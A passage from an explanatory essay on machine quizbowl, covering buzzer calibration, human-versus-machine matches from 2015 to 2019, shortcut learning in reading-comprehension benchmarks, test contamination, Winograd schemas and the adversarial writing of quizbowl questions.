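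To score a guesser alone, Rodriguez and colleagues assumed a perfect buzzer that answers as soon as the guess is right. A guesser sometimes finds the right answer and then switches to a wrong one, so in the stable version of the measure a guess earns credit only if all later guesses are also right. They still found that the curve gives too much credit for early answers on the most frequently played questions.

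The table gives the results on the test questions.

| Guesser | Accuracy after first sentence | Accuracy after whole question | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval system | 6.23% | 54.5% | 38.8% |
| Deep averaging network | 8.28% | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| BERT | 9.34% | 47.0% | 31.6% |
| Recurrent network | 7.86% | 46.4% | 23.3% |
| Linear model | 1.58% | 9.25% | 4.96% |

BERT did best after one sentence, but the retrieval system, which does little more than count shared words, had the most expected wins. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the models that use word order gave too much weight to unimportant parts of the question, and that training on single sentences left them badly prepared for whole questions. They also found signs that the neural networks were matching patterns of words, much as the retrieval system does.

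None of the guessers reached 10 per cent accuracy after the first sentence, though the opening clues are also hard for the best human players. Part of the problem was that the answers to 17.9 per cent of the test questions never occurred in the training questions, so no guesser could have scored more than about 82 per cent even with the full question.

### When to buzz

Under the usual American rules, a correct answer to a tossup earns 10 points, and a wrong answer that interrupts the question loses 5. The opponent can then hear the rest of the question without competition for the buzzer and may earn 10. The dissertation quotes Ken Jennings calling a wrong answer in quizbowl "extraordinarily costly".

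A simple calculation shows how costly. It is only an illustration and leaves out bonuses. Suppose that a player's answer has probability p of being right, and that the opponent always scores after a wrong one. A right answer then improves the player's position relative to the opponent by 10 points, and a wrong one worsens it by 15. On average, buzzing is worth

10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15.

Whether that is good enough depends on what would happen if the player waited.

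| If the player waits | Value of waiting | Buzz if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will score | 0 | 0.6 |
| The opponent will certainly score | −10 | 0.2 |

In the first case, buzzing is worthwhile only if 25p − 15 is greater than 0. In the second, the player is about to fall 10 points behind anyway, so a buzz that loses 9 points on average is still an improvement. An answer that is probably wrong can therefore be worth giving if the opponent is about to buzz. But if the opponent has already answered wrongly, the player has no rival for the question and should wait for the giveaway.

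The assumption that the opponent always scores after a wrong buzz is reasonable for strong players, who rarely miss a giveaway. If the opponent scored only 60 per cent of the time, the threshold in the first case would fall from 0.6 to about 0.52. Bonuses would lower both thresholds in the table, because they make winning the tossup more valuable while the penalty stays at 5 points.

Watson could use a fairly steady threshold for most of a *Jeopardy!* game because it saw the whole clue before deciding. A quizbowl player has to decide whether to buzz after every word. Waiting for another clue makes the player's answer more likely to be right, but the opponent may recognise that clue and buzz first.

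### Why raw probabilities made a poor buzzer

A player needs a reasonably calibrated estimate of p to apply these thresholds. The neural guesser already assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the simplest buzzer buzzes when the top probability passes a fixed threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues tried this first, and it worked very badly. The probability of the top guess was often higher than its real chance of being right, especially early in the question, when the guesser had few clues.

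Their solution was to train a second model to judge the first model's guesses. After each word, the second model receives the scores of the guesser's top ten answers, the gaps between them, and how the scores have changed. An answer whose score has risen steadily is more likely to be right than one that has just appeared at the top. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a guesser whose top answer changes from the Hope Diamond to *Parasaurolophus*, a dinosaur, and then to the Tennis Court Oath. Its latest answer is probably wrong, whatever probability the guesser assigns to it.

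They trained the buzzer on 16,706 questions that the guesser had not been trained on, because its confidence on familiar questions would be a poor guide to its confidence on new ones. The buzzer learned to press only when the top guess was right. They built two versions, a simple feed-forward network and a recurrent network, which can keep track of earlier guesses.

A question about the clarinet shows how the three buzzers differ. The fixed-threshold buzzer interrupted after the words "This instrument plays the" and answered "bassoon". The feed-forward buzzer waited until the second sentence but gave the same wrong answer. The recurrent buzzer waited until the start of the third sentence, when the guesser's answer was already "clarinet". It still buzzed well before the first human player to get the question right. Other people had guessed the violin, the oboe and the flute.

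The next table compares the buzzers on validation questions, all with the recurrent network as the guesser. The score appears to be the average points per question by which the system led or trailed a human opponent.

| Buzzer | Correct decisions to buzz or wait | Expected wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | – | 0.013 | −9.98 |
| Feed-forward network | 84.0% | 0.272 | −2.31 |
| Recurrent network | 84.9% | 0.302 | −1.01 |
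| Perfect buzzer | 100% | 0.502 | 2.19 |

On this reading, the fixed threshold did about as badly as a machine that never buzzed against an opponent who never missed. Better buzzing raised expected wins from 1 per cent to 30 per cent without any change to the guesser. (These figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table, where the same type of guesser with a perfect buzzer scored much lower, even on development questions.)

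The recurrent buzzer still trailed its opponents slightly, but the simulated matches put it at a disadvantage. The records don't show what a person would have answered if the machine had buzzed first and been wrong, so Rodriguez and colleagues assumed that the person would have been right. That assumption is more realistic for champions than for the website's average player, who was right only 60 per cent of the time.

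The buzzer also plays the same way against a novice as against a champion, buzzing whenever the estimated chance of a correct guess is above 0.5. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a stronger buzzer would sometimes hold back a correct answer to give the opponent time to make a mistake and lose 5 points.

Calibration remains a problem for newer systems. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) found that language models were overconfident early in questions and generally less well calibrated than people. The 2026 QANTA competition still measures calibration, along with correct answers and the ability to answer early without too much risk, according to *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026).

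### Matches against people, 2015 to 2017

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested their systems in public, mostly against strong trivia players. The computers received the text of each question word by word instead of listening to the moderator. *Human-Computer Question Answering* (Boyd-Graber, Feng and Rodriguez, 2018) compares this to the way deaf students play. The table lists how these systems, all now obsolete, did on ordinary tournament questions, before the organisers turned to questions written to defeat machines.

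| Event | System | Human side | Result (machine first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school national championship, 2015 | Rodriguez and colleagues | Tournament organisers | Tie |
| University of Washington, 2015 | Rodriguez and colleagues | Ken Jennings | Machine won |
| High school national championship, 2016 | Rodriguez and colleagues | Experienced players | 145–345 |
| Workshop at NAACL, a language-technology conference, 2016 | Studio Ousia | High school team | Humans won |
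| High school national championship, 2017 | Rodriguez and colleagues | Experienced players | 260–215 |
| Workshop at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, 2017 | Studio Ousia | Six quiz experts | 425–200 |

The first match ended in a tie only because the software stopped instead of going on to tiebreakers. The win over Jennings attracts attention because of Watson, but much the same system lost by 200 points the following year. The 2017 win was so narrow that, at 10 points a question, the result would have been different if the other side had won three of the machine's questions. In an exhibition match that year, the system also missed a question about SpaceX, whose success in driving down the cost of rocket launches was too recent to feature in most of its training questions.

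The 2017 system combined the retrieval guesser with the recurrent buzzer. A further component predicted what type of thing the answer was. It did not improve accuracy, but it made the system's top five guesses, which the audience could see on a screen, look more plausible. Spectators may well have thought the machine reasoned better than it did.

Studio Ousia, a Japanese company, had the most decisive win. Its opponents at NIPS included David Farris, a mathematician who had won three national championships, and Raj Dhuwalia, a former *Jeopardy!* champion who had also won $250,000 on another television quiz. *Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System* (Yamada, Tamaki and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple buzzing rule. The system answered once the score of its best guess passed 0.6, but never before the 15th word, because its early guesses were unstable. A fixed threshold worked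 partly because the score came from a separate model trained to predict whether an answer was correct. Rodriguez and colleagues had applied their threshold directly to the guesser's probabilities.

In tests on their own data, Yamada and colleagues report an accuracy of 56 per cent after one sentence and 97 per cent after the whole question. Rodriguez and colleagues' best guessers achieved 9 and 55 per cent, but on a very different test. Yamada and colleagues left out questions whose answers occurred fewer than five times in their data, and chose the test questions at random from the same collection as the training questions. Rodriguez and colleagues tested on later championship questions, many with answers that were new to the system. In the NIPS competition, Studio Ousia's accuracy was 85 per cent, well ahead of the next best entry's 67.5 per cent.

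Much of the system's accuracy on early clues came from retrieval. With its neural networks alone, it answered 34 per cent of questions correctly after the first sentence. Adding searches for matching words in Wikipedia and old quizbowl questions raised that to 56 per cent.

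## Right answers by shortcut

Studio Ousia's system owed much of its accuracy on early clues to searches for matching words. Word matching is a shortcut because it often finds the answer without the skill that the writer of an obscure opening clue wants to test. A machine that finds enough shortcuts can equal the human score on a benchmark and still lack the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.

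### Words that give the answer away

A program can sometimes answer a question from a single word. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, give the example of "martensite", which in quizbowl occurs only in questions about steel, so a program can answer "steel" whenever it finds that word. They also quote a question about Puccini's *Madama Butterfly* that names the aria "Un Bel Di" in its first sentence. A computer can easily store every song in a composer's operas, which few people memorise.

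Rodriguez and colleagues looked for this kind of matching in the guessers they had trained on the QANTA questions. They compared BERT with the retrieval system, which can only match words. Once they had seen the full text, the two systems got mostly the same questions right and mostly the same ones wrong. BERT may have learned to match words too, but two very different methods would also agree if some questions were easier than others. All the guessers did much worse, for example, on answers with seven or fewer training questions, which made up at least half of the test.

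Individual questions give more direct evidence. One opened with the clue that a holder of this title commissioned miniatures for the story collection *Tales of a Parrot*. Every model answered "Mughal emperors" after that sentence, although they usually failed on opening clues. A training question had included the clue that a holder of this title commissioned an artist to work on miniatures for books such as the *Tutinama*, which is Persian for "Tales of a Parrot". The two clues share so much wording that the models didn't need to know any Persian.

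Another question was about turbulence, and only the recurrent network got it right from the first sentence. The word "phenomenon" occurs 23 times in the 27 training questions about turbulence, and "model" occurs 17 times. When Rodriguez and colleagues deleted "phenomenon" from the test question, the network changed its answer to "Ising model", a mathematical model of magnetism. Replacing "phenomenon" with "event", or "model" with "representation", also produced wrong answers. A physicist would hardly notice these changes. However, the network had originally given turbulence a score of only 0.0113, so a good buzzer would probably have waited for another clue.

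Matching words can also produce wrong answers. A question about Spain mentioned Thomas Jefferson, the Ohio River and Florida, and the recurrent network answered "United States". Rodriguez and colleagues examined all 36 questions that this network still got wrong at the end despite having at least 25 training questions for the answer. In 17 of them, it named the wrong country.

### Answers from part of the input

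A reading comprehension benchmark gives the system both a passage and a question, so researchers can look for shortcuts by taking one of them away. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did this by pairing passages with random questions, or questions with scrambled passages, and running existing models on the result. The table gives some of their scores. The SQuAD score is F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the accepted one. The others are percentages of correct answers.

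| Benchmark | Task | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Fill a gap in the sentence that follows 20 sentences of a story | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | The same | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Who-did-What | Supply a person's name missing from a news sentence | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | Supply a name missing from a news summary | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
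| SQuAD | Find the answer in a paragraph | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The model did slightly better on verbs and prepositions without the story. This makes sense because the "question" is a sentence with a gap, and its grammar often shows which preposition fits. The model is using real knowledge of English, but the benchmark is meant to test whether it can follow a story. On Who-did-What, a model that never saw the right question still chose the correct name from an average of 3.5 candidates more than half the time.

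The bAbI tasks, 20 sets of artificial questions with a vocabulary of about 150 words, were worse still. A model given only the passage got more than half of the answers right on 14 of the tasks, and all of them on one. Exam questions written by people can have the same fault. *STARC* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, correctly guessed the answers to nearly half of the multiple-choice questions in the RACE exam collection without the passage. Forty per cent could be guessed from the answer options alone, while random guessing among four options would get 25 per cent right.

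Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed". But Feng, Wallace and colleagues found in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) that a model could answer SQuAD questions with most of the words missing. They repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to the model, as long as its answer stayed the same. One question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model gave the correct answer, his Colorado Springs experiments, with a confidence of 0.78. With only the word "did" left, the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

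The shortened questions averaged just over two words. People who saw them scored 31.7 F1, against 80.6 for people who saw the full questions. In another example, the passage says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The word "Broncos" is removed early in the shortening, and after that nobody can tell which team the question means. The model still chose the Broncos' practice ground and was about as confident as before.

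The two SQuAD results are compatible. Kaushik and Lipton's model saw only the passage, which could answer several possible questions, so it usually failed. Feng and colleagues searched each question for a few words that would keep the model's answer the same, and those words may have little effect when the question is complete. Their experiment mainly shows that the model didn't detect when a question had stopped making sense. They reduced the problem by training the model to give uncertain predictions on shortened questions. On average, questions could then be cut only to 5.0 words, rather than 2.3, before the answer changed, and accuracy on normal questions didn't fall.

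Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber blame SQuAD's shortcuts on the way people wrote its questions. Paid online workers wrote each question as quickly as they could, and having the passage in front of them encouraged them to leave usable clues.

### Skipping a step

Some benchmarks are designed to make a machine combine facts. *HotpotQA* (2018) supplies ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each question, two of which contain the facts the answer depends on. Its creators judged that most of the questions need a fact from each of those two paragraphs.

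Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* with a version of BERT that read each paragraph separately and took its answer from the one that seemed most likely to contain it. The model could not combine information from two paragraphs, but it scored 67 F1, when the best system on the benchmark scored about 70.

One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can skip the first step.

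Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions of this type by hand. Only 27 needed both steps. In 35, the other paragraphs contained no rival answer of the right kind, and in 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer. Eight had only one step, and the other four had faulty answers. People could skip steps too. Graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when one of the two important ones was missing.

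The obvious fix, choosing more confusing paragraphs, cut the model's score to 47, but training on similar paragraphs brought it back up to 60. The score fell to about 38 when the model had to search a much larger part of Wikipedia, largely because the search often missed the right paragraphs. The model scored close to chance on questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first. A later benchmark, *MuSiQue* (2021), joins single-step questions so that the answer to one forms part of the next, and keeps only combinations that seem to need every step.

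### Remembering the test

A language model may also have been trained on the test questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. The danger is obvious for trivia, because Rodriguez and colleagues found their questions on public websites, and language models learn from text on the web.

Removing exact copies from the training data isn't enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions may remain and still point to the answer. The Mughal emperors question is a small example, since the training data contained text closely related to the clue, but not the clue itself.

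*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and judged 13.8 per cent of them contaminated. The figure for philosophy was 66.7 per cent, but that is probably only six of about nine questions. Rewording questions is one way to look for memorised answers. On a smaller set of 100 questions, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points when the questions referred to things indirectly, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. However, indirect questions may be harder even for someone who has never seen the originals.

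A drop in score on reworded questions can be misleading. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that even models with no special exposure to HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible ending to a text, scored about 21 points lower on a reworded version. They therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from that of each model they were checking. When they tried this method on models whose training was known, those trained on the test itself had an extra advantage of 18.7 points on the original wording, while those trained only on legitimate material had none.

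They then applied it to 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on four benchmarks. The models ranked in almost the same order on the reworded questions as on the originals (a correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. The largest effect for a single model on one benchmark was 16.4 points, but such cases were rare.

This is reassuring when comparing two models, but less so when comparing models with people, because contamination that raises every model's score equally leaves their ranking unchanged but still raises their scores relative to the human baseline. Rewording questions also doesn't catch a model that has memorised the reworded version. Xiao and Cheng could detect those models only with newly written questions. Quizbowl has an advantage here because its writers produce thousands of new questions every year.

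In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions, including factoid questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. GPT-4.1 got 38.3 per cent of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording and 37.4 per cent on average across the different wordings. If it had memorised the test, its score should have fallen much further. Results on individual questions changed much more than these averages suggest. Models often got the original wording right and a new one wrong, but they also often did the reverse, which memorised answers can't explain.

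Faghih and colleagues report that up to 23 per cent of questions got a different mark after rewording. Not all of these changes involved a right answer, because a model that declines to answer gets a separate mark. GPT-3.5's mark changed on 21.8 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, but it got only 9.1 per cent right originally and 6.8 per cent by its most common result across wordings, so at least a quarter of the changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for every model. A few of the new wordings may have changed the problem, since human checkers agreed that 92 to 98 per cent of the pairs they saw asked the same thing.

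Only some of the findings from 2018 and 2019 clearly apply to modern models. The word "martensite" still gives away the answer "steel", and a question that offers only one animal still has only one possible answer. But a modern model would not necessarily miss "turbulence" because of one synonym, or answer a question that consists only of the word "did". Models from 2025 were still sensitive to wording, but this had little effect on their average scores on factoid questions. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

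### Levesque's remedy

The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque thought better questions could keep shortcuts out. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) asked what it means when "cheap tricks" can produce a good imitation of intelligent behaviour. He argued that the science of AI should study the behaviour itself, including what it depends on, and not settle for a good semblance of it. He rejected the conclusions that intelligence is just a bag of tricks and that behaviour is too weak a standard for intelligence.

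The practical remedy was the Winograd schema. Its standard example is the pair of sentences about the trophy and the suitcase. To interpret both correctly, a reader seems to need to know that a thing won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

Pairing the sentences prevents many shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right for only one of them and does no better than chance. A shortcut can help only if it uses the word that changes, and further rules exclude pairs in which that word makes the answer obvious. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car and a school bus can't use "fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

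Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern offered these questions as an alternative to the Turing test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Isaak and Michael, in *Tackling the Winograd Schema Challenge Through Machine Logical Inferences*, report Levesque's early view that anything that answers a series of them correctly is probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". On that view, passing is close to sufficient for thinking, as in Turing's game, and not just a minimum requirement.

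### How language models solved the schemas

At first the schemas looked very hard, as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts. Six systems entered a 2016 contest of 60 similar pronoun problems from books and other published texts. The best got 58 per cent right. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on one version of the schemas than a program that always gave the most common answer.

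Within a year, researchers made a breakthrough by taking language models that had learned from a huge amount of text and training them further on pronoun problems. In May 2019, Kocijan and others reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences. In November, a group that had collected about 44,000 similar problems from online workers reached 90.1 per cent, compared with around 95 per cent for people.

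Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, asked whether rising scores reflected real progress, and found that word associations could, after all, solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can pick the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. But a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57 per cent, so these shortcuts alone can't explain a score of 90 per cent.

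Kocijan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which researchers attributed high scores to lenient scoring, remaining patterns in the data and leakage from the training text. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these problems. However, the researchers studied systems specially trained on such questions, and their analysis doesn't extend to later models that learned without that training.

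Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, also helped write this history. They concluded that the schemas were easy for people and easy to mark but were not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do the same. They admitted that the sentences covered only a small part of everyday knowledge, and that asking for explanations might have made the test more convincing, though much harder to mark.

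Others had predicted this outcome, which weakens any suspicion that the standard was changed once a machine had met it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and bring nobody closer to understanding language. The language researcher Eduard Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student at the time of the 2019 result. The argument about method is also sound however good language models have since become. The claim that there was little evidence of reliable common sense in such models is a judgement from 2022 and needs fresh evidence today.

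### When a cue is legitimate

People use cues and memory too, so a rule that disqualified machines for using cues would also disqualify most trivia champions. Quizbowl players study old questions, and the graduate students who answered HotpotQA questions with a paragraph missing must have relied on clues like the ones the machine used. Nobody would call it cheating when a metallurgist buzzes as soon as she hears "martensite", a hard form of steel.

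A better way to tell knowledge from a shortcut is to ask whether the cue holds outside the benchmark. Martensite is related to steel, so associating the two is knowledge, though rather thin. The link between "phenomenon" and turbulence exists only because quizbowl writers tend to phrase their questions in a certain way. Picking the only animal among ten paragraphs also depends on the benchmark, because adding a paragraph about gorillas would leave two animals to choose from.

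Some cases fall in between. In one Winograd sentence, Joe has sold his house, bought a new one and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. Kocijan and colleagues object that a machine can work out what "it" means by counting phrases, because "moving out of his old house" is far more common on the web than "moving out of his new house". But that phrase is more common because people usually move out of their old houses, so the count reflects a fact about the world. It would still mislead a machine in a story where Joe hates the new house and leaves after a week.

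Experiments can distinguish legitimate knowledge from shortcuts to some extent. An answer based on legitimate knowledge should stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and should change when the meaning does, as in the trophy and suitcase example. The same knowledge should also help with other questions. Someone who knows about martensite can say what happens to steel when it cools very quickly, but the rule "if martensite, then steel" doesn't help with that question.

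What counts as a shortcut also depends on what the question is meant to test. A factoid question mostly tests memory, so it should reward remembering the fact, and only remembering the question itself is a shortcut. If a question is meant to test two-step reasoning, remembering the final answer is a shortcut even if the answer is true. Quizbowl questions test both memory and reasoning, often in the same sentence, and their writers choose clues with human memories in mind. The writers can remove many of the cues a machine uses if they can see, while writing, which words it relies on.

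## Writing questions while watching the machine answer

In 2018 Wallace and colleagues built a website that showed quizbowl writers, as they typed, which words a machine was relying on. The researchers wanted questions that machines would get wrong but people could still answer. The full version of *Trick Me If You Can*, published in 2019, reports how 115 writers used the site and how people and machines did on their questions.

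Wallace and colleagues used human writers partly because automatic rewording lost too much information. When they tried a rewording program on 200 short quizbowl sentences, only six kept all their information. In one case, the program turned an elegy by Percy Shelley on the death of John Keats into an elegy on the death of Percy Shelley.

### What the writer saw

The writer chose an answer that occurred in the machine's training questions and began to type a question. The screen showed the machine's top five guesses and updated them as the writer typed. If the first guess was right, the screen also showed the point in the question where the machine had first guessed correctly. Another panel highlighted the words that led to the guess and displayed similar clues from old questions. The writer could change a highlighted word and see whether the guess changed.

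Writers tried to make the machine answer wrongly, or at least later. Each question still had to end with a giveaway clue, so Wallace and colleagues expected the machine to get many of them right by the end. Writers had no time limit and could submit a question even if they couldn't beat the machine.

The writers came from the quizbowl community and competed for prizes. The University of Maryland's web page for one contest, *Human-Computer Question Answering Competition at UMD*, said that questions should be accurate, interesting and progressively easier for both people and computers. Writers could use only answers that had come up at least three times in mainstream tournaments. The organisers reasoned that a computer that got such a question wrong must have misunderstood it rather than lacked information. But the computer could still lack information, because its data may include many questions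 about an answer without including a particular clue.

Several writers told Wallace and colleagues that the site was most useful for finding overused "stock" clues. One had written a question about the Congress of Vienna, the peace conference of 1814–15, which mentioned that Kraków became a free city, and the machine recognised the clue immediately. A machine trained on old questions can therefore help writers improve questions for human players too.

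### Finding the important words

In the first round, the writers faced a retrieval system that searched old quizbowl questions and Wikipedia. The search software could easily highlight the words that matched its stored text. In the second round, they faced either a retrieval system or a recurrent neural network, both with more training questions. The network had no stored text to match, so Wallace and colleagues had to calculate which words mattered.

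The most direct method is to remove each word in turn and measure how much the probability of the network's answer falls. They used a faster estimate. Let f be that probability, and let v_i be the list of 300 numbers, called an embedding, that represents word i. The gradient ∂f/∂v_i says how quickly f changes when each of those numbers changes slightly. The formula is

importance of word i = ∂f/∂v_i · v_i,

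where the dot means multiplying each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adding the results.

Suppose a word is represented by only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the gradient is 0.1 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The word's importance is 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.15. Setting both numbers to zero, which is roughly the same as deleting the word, should lower the probability by about 15 percentage points.

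The estimate assumes that f keeps changing at the same rate until the numbers reach zero, which is rarely exactly true. It also treats each word separately. If either of two names would give away the answer, removing one may make little difference, so the highlighting may understate the importance of both.

Changing the highlighted words didn't always work. One writer kept editing a question about the Louisiana politician Huey Long, for example by replacing the name Charles Coughlin with a description of a Catholic priest who hosted a radio show. The network answered "Huey Long" every time, and the writer gave up.

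### Rewriting a question about Brahms

Wallace and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about the composer Johannes Brahms. The first draft said that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer some pieces on which he based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The machine had identified Brahms by the word "composer", before it reached the title, so Pohl's name was enough. The writer saw that the name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article.

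In the next draft, the writer replaced Pohl's name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", the city's musical society. This kept a program from matching the name but still let a person who knew the story identify him. The writer also removed the title of the piece, named its theme ("Chorale St. Antoni") and added that Ignaz Pleyel might have composed the theme. After these changes, the machine guessed Chopin.

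The writer then added a second sentence, which said that the composer turned the theme into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" during a summer in Tutzing, Bavaria. The machine recognised the title and answered "Brahms" again. It failed when the writer translated the title into German, as "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn". Someone who knows the piece would probably recognise the German title even with very little German. But this change tests vocabulary rather than reasoning, and a machine trained on enough German concert programmes would still answer correctly.

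The University of Maryland's press release about the study, *Seeing How Computers “Think” Helps Humans Stump Machines*, simplifies the example. In its version, the writer only replaces Pohl's name with his job, and the machine fails. In the fuller account, the writer changed several things at once, so the missing name may not be the only reason the machine chose Chopin.

A replacement also has to keep enough information for people to answer. In Maryland Today's *What Is … a Research-Inspired Route to “Jeopardy!”?*, Boyd-Graber explained that the Maryland system linked the name "Ignaz Pleyel" to Brahms, and that replacing it with "a 19th-century pianist and composer" would defeat the system. But that description fits many people, so human players would lose the clue as well. Even the name wasn't always enough for a machine to answer correctly, because the draft that produced the answer "Chopin"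 included it.

Some edits introduced mistakes. In a question about conic sections, the curves made by slicing through a cone, a writer replaced the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" with a description of the solid as one "whose area is given by one-third Pi r squared times height". The edit worked, and the machine changed its answer to "sphere", but the formula gives a cone's volume, not its area.

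### The questions and the human check

The writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against the retrieval system and 406 against the neural network. The project's web page, QANTA's *Adversarial Writing of Quiz Bowl Questions*, also has the full editing histories. Most of the finished questions look ordinary. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, one question is about the flame test, in which chemists identify ions by the colour they give a flame. It begins with a bead of borax, goes on to thallium poisoning, and ends by asking for a technique in which ions "give a colorful result in the presence of heat".

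It is easy to write questions that machines can't answer if people can't answer them either. Wallace and colleagues therefore mixed 60 adversarial questions with 60 from a high school national championship and had someone read them to current and former college players.

| | Adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89.7% | 84.2% |
| Average share of the question heard before the buzz | 58.4% | 71.7% |

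The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), but the difference in buzzing is much less likely to be (p = 0.0047). The adversarial questions were no harder for these players and may have been easier. One possible reason is that they were shorter, averaging 107 words against 134 for ordinary questions, so the easy clues at the end may have made up a larger part of each one. Writers concentrating on the machine may also have made the early clues easier for people.

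The check covered only 60 questions, a small part of the collection. Wallace and colleagues had already reported the same human results in a workshop paper of July 2018, when they had 651 questions, all written against the retrieval system, so the 60 included none that writers later aimed at the neural network. Wallace and colleagues expected the rest to be about as difficult because they had gone through the same submission process. Later matches supported this, since players of several levels found the questions about as hard as ordinary ones.

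### How much the machines lost

In the first round, a deep averaging network, which ignores word order, correctly answered 54.1 per cent of complete ordinary questions but only 32.4 per cent of adversarial ones, even though the writers had never seen its guesses. In the journal version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues report that all the machines did badly on the opening clues of both types of question. The gap appeared in the middle third of the question, where players most often buzz.

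Unfamiliar answers don't explain the fall. On average, the machines had trained on 14.9 questions for each answer in the adversarial set and 16.9 for each answer in the ordinary test. The adversarial questions shared slightly more of their individual words with training questions about the same answer than ordinary questions did (40 per cent against 37), but fewer of their names of people, places and works (38 per cent against 46). They also contained only about nine such names each, compared with twelve or thirteen in an ordinary question, so some of the difficulty may come from having fewer clues to match.

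In the second round, questions aimed at the retrieval system again fooled the neural networks too. Questions aimed at the recurrent network fooled the neural networks but had little effect on the retrieval system.

The names in the questions help to explain this. Writers trying to beat the retrieval system had to remove the rare names it matched, and those names were useful to every machine. Only 35 per cent of the names in their questions also occurred in training questions about the same answer, compared with 44 per cent in questions aimed at the neural network, which was almost the same as in ordinary questions. Writers could confuse the network by changing the phrasing, which left in names that the retrieval system could still match.

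Adding a clue could also make the network perform worse. In a question about Tiananmen Square, it buzzed correctly at the name of a newspaper, the *World Economic Herald*. A writer then added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders running from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. The network no longer buzzed at the newspaper. A retrieval system mostly ignores a phrase that matches nothing, but the network combines all the words it reads, so an irrelevant word can weaken the effect of a good clue.

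A question that defeats several types of machine is better evidence of a missing ability than one that defeats a single network. But these machines had all learned from old quizbowl questions, so they may have shared weaknesses that a machine trained differently would not have.

### The live matches

The first public match on adversarial questions was in June 2018 at PACE-NSC, a high school championship. A team of national-level players faced Studio Ousia's system, which had beaten a team of quiz experts on ordinary questions six months earlier. On 40 tossups from the set aimed at the retrieval system, the human team won 300–30. Wallace and colleagues considered the two human teams comparable, but a single match with different players can't show exactly how much of the change in result was due to the questions.

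Studio Ousia's system did well in the first half of ordinary questions, where the clues are hard for people, but on adversarial questions it struggled there, as people do. The writers had removed much of its early advantage. Even a moderate delay can lose a tossup to a faster opponent, which may be why the score was so one-sided.

A larger event followed at the University of Maryland on 15 December 2018. Seven human teams, from high school players to *Jeopardy!* champions, played against machines on more than 400 questions written to fool the recurrent network. The human teams won every match, though a few of the weaker ones had close games. The best computer entry, FYY, was based on BERT and lost to a human team in the playoffs. A human team named Rage Against the Machine won the event.

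The advantage soon shrank. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) describes a match in May 2019 in which four *Jeopardy!* champions beat the Maryland system by only 190–160. The computer was at least as quick and accurate as the champions on straightforward facts, but had more trouble with what one of them, Roger Craig, called "squishy questions". Craig thought his team would have won about 60 per cent of repeated matches.

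### Six kinds of difficulty

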